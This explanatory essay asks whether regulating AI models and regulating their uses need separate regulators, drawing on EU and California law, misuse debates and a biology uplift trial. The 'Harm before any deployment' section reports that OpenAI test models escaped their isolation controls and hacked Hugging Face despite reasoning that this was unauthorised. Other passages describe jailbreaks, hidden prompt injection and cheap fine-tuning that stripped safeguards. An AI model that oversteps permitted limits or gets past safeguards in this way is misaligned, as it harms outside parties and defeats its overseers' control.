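# Why regulating AI models and regulating their uses call for different expertise and institutions

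## The two layers and the argument for two kinds of regulator

A government that wants to regulate artificial intelligence has to decide what its rules apply to. Some rules apply to the model layer, which means the trained AI model and its developer's decisions about training, testing, safeguards and release. Others apply to the deployment layer, which means the products and settings in which people use a model, and the decisions of those who build and run them. Some writers would rather regulate the largest AI companies as such. Laws for both layers already exist. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly binds the developers of the most capable models, while the European Union's rules on high-risk applications mainly concern use, as Sabbah and Uziel (2026) point out in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*.

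Some lawyers and policy researchers argue that the two layers need different regulators because they require different expertise. Judging that claim takes a rough understanding of how a model gets from the company that trains it to the people it affects.

### How a general-purpose model reaches its users

The developer is the company that trains the model (EU law calls it the provider of the model). Training a language model starts with having it predict missing words in a huge body of text. The training process adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions improve. This training isn't aimed at a particular job such as reading X-rays. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main difference from older, task-specific AI, which a company trained on data about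 the one thing it wanted to predict. A general-purpose model can do many tasks that its developer never had in mind.

Training produces a model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines as the trained parameters plus the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. A bank clerk cannot use a model on its own. A product combines the model with at least an interface, and often standing instructions, filters or a link to a database. EU law calls this combination an AI system.

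The distinction between model and product can determine who is prosecuted. In China's AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

Before release, developers normally add safeguards, which are measures that limit what users can get a model to do. They can train the model itself to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers or limits on who gets access.

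The developer then has to make the model available to users. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways of doing this. The developer may run a public chatbot, or offer an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it has no practical way of taking the model back. Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites.

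A downstream developer is a company that modifies another company's model or builds a product on it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term only for companies that modify a model. They explain that such companies exist because the original developer is unlikely to have the capacity or the sector knowledge to adapt its model to every trade. The deployer, at the end of the chain, is an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank.

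The sources use these terms in different ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the roles in the EU's AI Act much as above, with a provider of the model, a provider of the system and a deployer. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, use "application deployer" for the company that offers the product, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for whoever adapts a model for a particular use.

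### Model M

In an invented example, a developer trains a general-purpose model, Model M, and sells it to a bank, whose engineers turn it into a guidance service for customers. A medical-software company fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on specialised data, and a hospital uses the resulting product for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Employers use Model M to sort job applications. The developer also offers it directly to the public as a general assistant.

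The medical-software company is a downstream developer, the hospital is a deployer, and the bank is both. The model's developer trains the model and also runs a product, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT.

### What a regulator does

Regulators in any field have roughly five tasks. They set standards, obtain information from the companies they supervise, test those companies' products (or have someone else test them), decide which activities to authorise, and enforce the rules. Anderljung and colleagues propose most of these measures for developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Their proposal includes standards, registration and reporting requirements that let a regulator see what developers are doing, and enforcement powers that might extend to licences.

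To enforce its rules, an agency needs legal authority, technical expertise and a budget, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. They add that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. If so, spending money to find out what companies do may achieve more than raising fines.

Two kinds of regulator could do this work for AI. A model regulator has powers over the developers of powerful models. A sector regulator oversees one field of activity or one kind of harm, such as finance, medicine or data protection, and most countries had many of these before AI chatbots existed. The same task would differ between the two. In authorisation, for example, a model regulator would decide whether the developer may release Model M at all, while a medicines or devices regulator would decide whether hospitals may use the triage product on patients.

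### Where the two-layer idea came from

Much of the two-layer idea took shape while the EU was writing its AI Act, which at first had only one layer, the regulation of uses. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, of April 2021, reserved the heavy duties for uses that posed high risks to safety or fundamental rights. It relied on existing authorities, with financial supervisors overseeing AI in banks. Much depended on a system's "intended purpose", as Boine and Rolnick (2023) noted in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it had no obvious place in the scheme. Lawmakers saw this problem before ChatGPT was released. During 2022 the Czech Presidency of the Council, the body of member-state governments, proposed to cover general-purpose AI whatever its use, and BSA,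 a software industry association, objected that this abandoned the focus on risky uses. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 included provisions on AI with many purposes, according to the European Parliament. ChatGPT had been released a week earlier. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, write Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Parliament added a "layered approach" to general-purpose AI in June 2023, and negotiators reached agreement that December after a 36-hour session. The resulting Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models alongside its rules for particular uses, which Caputo (2025) calls a two-tier system in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*.

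### The argument

The case for two kinds of regulator runs as follows.

1. Some risks follow a model into every use.
2. Other harms depend on the setting in which someone uses it.
3. Judging the one takes different knowledge from judging the other.
4. Different parties are in a position to prevent them.
5. One institution would do both jobs badly.
6. So there should be different regulators for the two layers, and those regulators must then coordinate.

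Caputo comes close to making this whole argument, describing rules for frontier models as a layer on top of sector rules, which lets sector regulators concentrate on the areas where they are most competent. But each premise can be disputed, though the dispute over (2) is mostly about how much follows from it.

Premise (1) concerns capability risks, which come mainly from what a model can do, whatever product it is placed in. Suppose Model M can break into computer networks. That ability is in the weights behind the triage product, the bank's service and the public assistant, though the assistant probably offers the easiest access to it. Anderljung and colleagues think sector rules will miss some of the most serious capability risks, because a dangerous capability can reach people whom nobody could list in advance. Those people could include criminals with an account, who are not supervised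 as a bank is.

Curl and Rozenshtein reply, in effect, that harms truly independent of context are rare. They accept that child sexual abuse material is harmful in any setting, but note that a model that can discuss virology in detail might help a weapon-maker or a vaccine laboratory. This seems to narrow premise (1) more than it refutes it. The premise requires only that the danger not depend on which product the model is in, and one malicious user with access is enough to meet that condition.

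Hardly anyone rejects premise (2). It concerns context harms, whose likelihood and size depend mainly on where, how and on whom someone uses a model. An error rate that bank customers would tolerate could kill a patient at triage. Even Anderljung and colleagues, who want rules for models, accept that how harmful a model's action is may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development.

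How much this leaves for the model layer is disputed, and Wang and colleagues think it leaves rather little. They argue that the many uses of a general-purpose model share no purpose, so a rule for the model can rely only on technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Legislators have used computing power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the EU Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Wang and colleagues consider such thresholds poor proxies for harm and call the rules based on them "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and impacts instead. One reason to regulate the model as well is that some defects pass from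 it into products, so a security hole in Model M may appear in every product built on it.

The same critics' argument also bears on premise (3). Assessing a capability risk takes capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, and people who know how to draw out what a model can do. Assessing the triage product takes clinicians. Wang and colleagues doubt how much the first kind of expertise can achieve, since the link between a model's test results and its performance on real tasks is often "quite tenuous". Their objection is strongest against using a general test score to show that Model M will be good at triage, and weaker against testing whether the model can write working attack code, which at least gives the tester a definite target.

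Premise (4) concerns who can stop a given harm. Williams and colleagues write that a downstream developer may lack the access or information to find the risks in a model it has modified, while the original developer is unlikely to foresee every modification. Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard, including the trained refusal to help with chemical weapons. Giving one party every duty would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, the objection raised in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

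Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT led to a remedy at the wrong point in the chain. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training, and lifted it once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may still have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

But the division is often less clean than premise (4) implies. Lawyers have a rule of thumb that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein work through the example of false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company behind the product could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree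 about which of these would have cost least.

The argument also depends heavily on premise (5), because somebody could accept the first four and still want a single AI agency with one department for models and another for uses. Such an agency might be cheaper, since two regulators each need their own authority, experts and budget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres, host models and sell finished applications, and Sabbah and Uziel conclude that no single organisation can capture the full scope of what such companies do. An advocate of one agency will take that as a reason to build a bigger organisation, while someone who wants two will say that no organisation could be big enough and that the effort should go into getting regulators to work together.

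The second half of (6) follows from this. If the triage product starts misjudging patients after the developer updates Model M, the health regulator will have the evidence of harm, but a different regulator will have power over the developer.

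## Which risks come from the model and which from its use

If the supervisors of banks, hospitals and employers would together catch every danger that matters in Model M, nobody would need a model regulator. Premise (1) implies that they wouldn't, because some risks are present in every use of the model. Under premise (2), other harms depend on the setting. It is difficult to decide which risks come from the model and which from its use.

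### What sector rules might miss

Anderljung and colleagues traced the gap they saw in sector rules to three problems with frontier models.

One difficulty is the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples, which other researchers dispute, include unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test a general-purpose model for every possible skill. Some skills appear only after release, when users find better ways of prompting the model or connect it to other software.

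Hacking has since more or less followed this pattern. In 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it worried about the model's skill at finding security holes. The company hadn't trained it on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic may well have expected, though, that the model would get better at hacking as it got better at programming.

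The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available. Users have found wordings that get around trained refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that a model reads on someone's behalf. Developers also can't guard against an ability they don't know about. In June 2026, Anthropic described breaking its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but this is the company's assessment of its own product and doesn't cover other developers' models.

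The proliferation problem arises because models cost far more to build than to run. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so far more people could misuse one than could make one. They might get access because the developer published the weights, a rival reproduced the model (usually within one or two years, according to the paper), or someone stole it.

Open models now seem to match the hacking skills of closed models sooner than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July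 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found it "significantly below" the latest frontier models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Thieves could steal Model M's weights before any bank or hospital becomes a customer, and terrorists or hostile governments who obtained them would ignore a regulator. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating a general-purpose model one application at a time is like a losing game of whac-a-mole (testimony on openparliament.ca). He applied the comparison only to the more extreme risks, and also wanted rules for applications.

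Anderljung and colleagues also limited their claim. They would leave a model built only to design toxic molecules to more targeted law, because it has one foreseeable purpose. Their argument was about future models, since they did not think any model on the market in 2023 had yet shown capabilities dangerous enough to raise this concern.

### An email that may or may not be phishing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and where.

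Their leading example is a phishing email. It might tell the recipient that a project deadline is near and that she needs to open an attachment. An honest project manager could send the same words. The attachment makes the email criminal, and the scammer doesn't show it to the model. So the only way to stop Model M from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails. The scammer has made an ordinary request, and every safeguard has worked as intended. In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user defeats a safeguard, which the developer can then try to repair.

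They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, since most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and to disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask even a completely truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself.

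On this view, defences belong mainly where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also catch messages that people wrote without AI.

Like Curl and Rozenshtein, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse images. The original version of their essay also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. They withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the subject consented, but added that preventing the model from making any nude images was still a worthwhile trade-off.

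That correction turns a claim about what is possible into a claim about what is worth giving up. If a developer can reasonably give up all nude images to prevent the abusive ones, it might also reasonably give up a narrow band of advice on virology. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd because so many people need them. How many people need the virology advice, and how bad the prevented harm would be, must be judged case by case. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier models, replied similarly in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

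*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) goes further by separating hard limits on a model's behaviour from efforts to make the model respond well to context. A developer might set such a limit by controlling what goes into the training data. If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, it doesn't matter that it can't tell who is asking. However, the paper lists the dual-use nature of knowledge as an open problem, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's original complaint.

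The developer also has information that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that detecting misuse afterwards is easier than refusing it in the moment, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account. They would require whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A developer can also choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or sell one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

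Even if safety is not a property of the model, it may still depend heavily on the model's developer, whose decisions about safeguards and release belong to the model layer. Developers lose most of these choices once they publish the weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can then remove the guardrails.

### Changing the setting, then the model

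Two comparisons help classify a risk. In the first, the model stays the same and the setting changes, meaning who uses the model, for what purpose, with which other resources and against what defences. In the second, the setting stays the same and the model changes. A risk is a context harm if the expected harm depends heavily on the setting and hardly at all on the model, and a capability risk if the reverse is true. Many risks will depend on both.

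The answer also depends on what takes Model M's place. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking at "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. That suggests replacing Model M with whatever the same person could otherwise have used, such as an older model or a search engine.

Phishing emails are a context harm because the harm depends mostly on who uses the model. Text from Model M that would be a nuisance coming from a marketing department becomes a crime when a fraudster sends it. Changing the fraudster's model makes little difference. By 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had found in small tests of their own that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person, so a fraudster who lost access to Model M could use one of those models instead.

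The result would be different if Model M could run the whole attack, from searching social media for a target to taking over the account and hiding the evidence. An older model might fail at that, so the choice of model would matter a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of this kind of ability.

The risk from a biased job screen comes partly from the model and partly from its use. Suppose a model rates applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower than others. If a recruiter reads every application, the effect may be small. If a company automatically rejects the bottom half, some applicants lose interviews because of the same tendency. If that company kept its process but switched to a model without the tendency, much of the harm would disappear. Some may remain, for example if the company has told the model to look for people like those it hired before.

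Both the employer and the developer could therefore reduce the harm, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that their argument applies "less strongly" to bias. Measuring how much each contributes would require running the same job applications through several models and several hiring processes, because a thought experiment can't show this.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is harder to attribute to either the model or its use. The setting matters, since a terrorist without a laboratory could do little with a model's advice. Whether the model matters too is an empirical question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to testing this. It kept the laboratory and the tasks the same and varied whether people had access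 to language models.

The study's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

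The main measure, which the researchers chose before the trial, was whether participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Still, there were signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true figure with 95% probability if the statistical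 model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Access to models could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

Leading models had done very well on written biology tests, outscoring experts on some. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why this didn't carry over to laboratory work in the trial. Experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and materials. And some skills are easier to pick up by watching than by reading, which may be why both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A real attacker would also need to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied.

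All this evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the practical work. But the models seem to have helped most with keeping cells alive, which is one of the practical difficulties Narayanan and Kapoor named.

The trial does not rule out that language models can help a novice make a virus. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. People may get better at using them. Participants who had used the models heavily did no better at growing cells, which suggests that access alone wasn't enough. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

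For novices with mid-2025 models, then, the laboratory and their own skill probably mattered more than whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A regulator that relied on this finding would have to repeat the trial as models improved, and perhaps run another with trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers.

### Harm before any deployment

The examples so far all involve somebody using a model for a purpose, but in July 2026 a model did serious damage without a user in the ordinary sense.

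OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models inside the company, with reduced safeguards so that it could find out what they could do. Without any human directing them, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

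OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

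No bank, hospital or employer had deployed the research model, so their regulators would have had no reason to look at it. Existing law did allow states to investigate after the harm. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. But premise (1) is about who could have foreseen the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument barely applies here. They wrote mainly about misuse, where the model lacks the facts that would reveal a criminal purpose. In this case the relevant facts were available. The models' recorded reasoning, parts of which OpenAI published, included remarks that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the models went ahead anyway. Their tendency to pursue a task beyond its permitted limits was therefore part of the problem, along with their capability.

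A much weaker model than the research model would presumably have stayed inside its test environment. But size alone may not explain why the research model took a larger part in the breach than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' doubts about rules based on a model's size or computing power.

The setting also mattered, because the same model might have done no harm with better isolation or an earlier halt to the tests. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. But the setting was the developer's own test environment, which only the developer could have changed. So a harm can depend heavily on its setting and still belong entirely to the model layer.

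### A range that shifts over time

Few of these risks come entirely from the model or entirely from its use. The risk of phishing emails comes mostly from use. The Hugging Face breach came mostly from the model, if the developer's testing arrangements count as part of the model layer. Biased hiring needs attention at both the model and the use level, and the risk of biological weapons may depend more on the model as models improve.

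A risk that can be managed by restricting one model may have to be managed elsewhere once similar models spread. If only one model can find a certain class of security hole, its developer can prevent a good deal of harm by restricting access to it. Once a free model can do the same, the restriction protects hardly anyone, and most of the work falls to the people who run and defend networks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks this has already happened with hacking. He reads a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users.

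Anderljung and colleagues foresaw something similar in 2023, writing that if millions of people could afford to create frontier models, more effort might have to go into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses. Uren's conclusion seems a little too strong as long as the best closed models stay several months ahead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software companies and others so that they could find and fix security flaws in their own code before a similar model became widely available. A model regulator could require that kind of head start. The organisations that run the software, including the banks and hospitals that sector regulators already supervise, would still be responsible for the repairs.

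## Rules aimed at the use, the model or the company

Under premise (4), different parties can prevent different harms. A legislator who accepts this still has to decide whom a rule should bind and what should trigger it. A rule could apply because a hospital uses Model M for triage, and the health regulator would then enforce it. It could apply because of a property of Model M itself, such as the computing power used to train it, which would require a model regulator. Or it could apply because the developer is a large AI company, regardless of which models it has, and the model regulator would then work more like a bank supervisor.

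California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was aimed at models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the final version would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to do so led to such a harm. An earlier version would also have created a Division of Frontier Models inside a state agency, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

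### Motors, hammers and word processors

The bill's critics thought it regulated the wrong thing. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for the bombs, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. The investment firm a16z made the same point about hammers.

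These comparisons work well against a law that demands a guarantee, but the final version of SB 1047 required only reasonable care. Marcus noted in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that people take liability for granted in cars, airplanes and medicine. Ng could answer that a car, unlike a motor, is already an application with a known purpose. But the motor comparison fits published weights much better than it fits a hosted model, because a motor manufacturer has no contact with a motor after selling it, whereas a developer that offers Model M through an API handles every request and can close an account.

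Published weights are also Howard's main concern. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishes release, which means giving others the weights and code, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. Weights can't hurt anyone until somebody runs them, and people can change them with little extra training. The Chinese model Qwen 2 produced an answer calling Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", while Dolphin, a version that others fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time, produced one calling it a sovereign state with a complex political status. Testing the original model would have been a poor way to predict how the modified one behaved. Howard concludes that the law should cover deployed systems and not release. He later added that, from what the Assembly's privacy committee had told him, the drafters had meant to define systems.

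This position is closer to model regulation than it sounds. Howard counts offering a model through an API as deployment, along with a company's internal use of its own model, even during training if the model is connected to outside systems. By that definition OpenAI was deploying the models that broke into Hugging Face, and a law using it could have covered the tests. He would even have kept a computing-power threshold to decide which systems the bill covered. The main disagreement is therefore over publishing weights. Howard is right that publication harms nobody by itself, but the developer can't undo it, and the people most likely to misuse the weights are the least likely to obey a law on deployment. A regulator that wants to prevent that misuse through the developer has to act before release.

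Advocates of regulating uses also argue that the expertise already exists. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, an American health-privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and now governs how AI tools handle patient data. This argument is persuasive for the triage product, but less so for a criminal using the public assistant, because no sector regulator supervises him. Howard answers that fraud and theft are already illegal whatever tool the criminal uses. Those laws may be enough for crimes that courts can punish and victims can recover from, but prosecution after a man-made pandemic would come too late.

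Regulating uses is not always the lighter option either. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that materially affected people's access to things like jobs and loans. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. A narrower definition would have avoided this, but the bill would also have made deployers answer technical questions about AI systems that, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, even expert researchers might struggle with.

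### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that they applied strictly to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

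Only the complaint about settings favours regulating uses. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to cover more models or to choose them better. An exemption for basic functions would be hard to reconcile with premise (1), since thieves could misuse Model M's weights even if every customer used it only to summarise meeting notes.

Newsom did not endorse a use-only approach. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting and should adopt safety protocols. He called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which is mostly evidence about models.

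### Asking the developer once

Another argument for regulating models is that it saves work. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie wants Britain to keep regulating AI at the point of use and add a regulator for the most powerful models. He writes that if the government wants models to resist jailbreaking, it can ask the frontier companies once or ask intermediaries thousands of times, and the intermediaries have neither the expertise nor the means to do it. The law regulates cars in both ways, by requiring manufacturers to fit seatbelts and by setting rules for drivers.

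This can be put as a condition. Suppose the developer can reduce some harm by changing the model once, at a cost of C. Alternatively, each of N deployers can achieve the same reduction in its own product at a cost of c. The duty belongs upstream, with the developer, when

C < N × c

Suppose attackers hide instructions in documents that Model M reads for its users. In this invented example, the developer could make the model resistant for $6 million, or each deployer could get the same protection by spending $15,000 to filter its documents. With 2,000 deployers, the filters would cost $30 million in total, so the duty should fall on the developer. The two options would cost the same with 400 deployers. If only 100 hospitals had the problem, they could solve it for $1.5 million, and making the developer do it would be wasteful.

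C has to include any useful work that the model now refuses to do, as well as the developer's own expenses, because a change to the model reaches every user. This is one way to express Ng's worry about motors. It is also why preventing phishing wouldn't justify making Model M refuse to write emails.

The condition fails when only the deployer can see the risk. Suppose the triage product misjudges patients at one hospital because its nurses write their notes in local abbreviations. The developer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, so there is no figure for C. It could send people to study each deployer's setting, at a cost of d for each one. The duty would then belong upstream only when

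C + N × d < N × c

With the same numbers as before, the developer would be the cheaper party only if d were below $12,000. In clinical work, finding the fault may well be most of the job, so d could be as large as c or larger. The developer would then never be the cheaper party, however many deployers there were. If hospitals reported the faults they found, d would fall, and the cheapest arrangement might be for hospitals to find faults and the developer to fix them.

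There are also harms that the deployer can't reduce, however much it spends. Ritchie's examples include a model that evades human control and does damage without a user. The duty to reduce such harms has to fall on the developer.

### Regulating AI as a technology

Comparing costs in this way assumes that somebody can estimate them. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for acting upstream because nobody can. By "systemic" regulation they mean rules for AI as a technology, including at the research and development stages, in addition to rules for particular applications. (Some other legal scholars use the term differently.)

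Arbel and colleagues think AI differs from earlier technologies because models pick up unexpected skills, are cheap to copy, have opaque inner workings and increasingly act on their own. Developers also have no reliable way to make a model pursue its goals while respecting human values, a problem researchers call alignment. Since both the benefits and the dangers are uncertain and the worst dangers are extreme, they favour precaution, with oversight before harm occurs.

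Arbel and colleagues open with an experiment in which researchers asked a model from Meta how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, and the new version gave step-by-step advice. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Arbel and colleagues accept that getting instructions isn't the hardest part of such an attack. The case supports Howard's point that safeguards in published weights don't last, so the developer's spending of C may achieve very little. But it also supports putting a duty on the developer before publication, because nobody could have fine-tuned the model without its weights.

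The proposal's list of risks runs from discrimination and fraud to unemployment, military uses and human extinction. Many of these are context harms, and a regulator for "AI as a technology" would know no more about hiring or lending than any other model regulator. The argument is most convincing for the risks that nobody downstream can control. Addressing discrimination in hiring would still require the rules for applications that Arbel and colleagues want to keep.

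### What a compute threshold captures

A rule for models has to specify which models it covers. SB 1047 used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives three reasons for using compute. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply to them. Others can also verify it fairly easily.

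Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, Ng compares this to judging motors by horsepower. He accepts that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but notes that either could run machinery in a laboratory that makes biological weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to allow for specialised models by setting a provisional threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

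Thresholds can miss capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which uses extra computing power to work through each question before answering. A threshold based on training doesn't count that computation. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan say that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Developers can also give a small model much of a large one's ability by distillation, which means training it on the large model's outputs.

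Thresholds can also cover too many models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that no model on the market had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the executive order adopted that figure. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, when many will be well behind the frontier.

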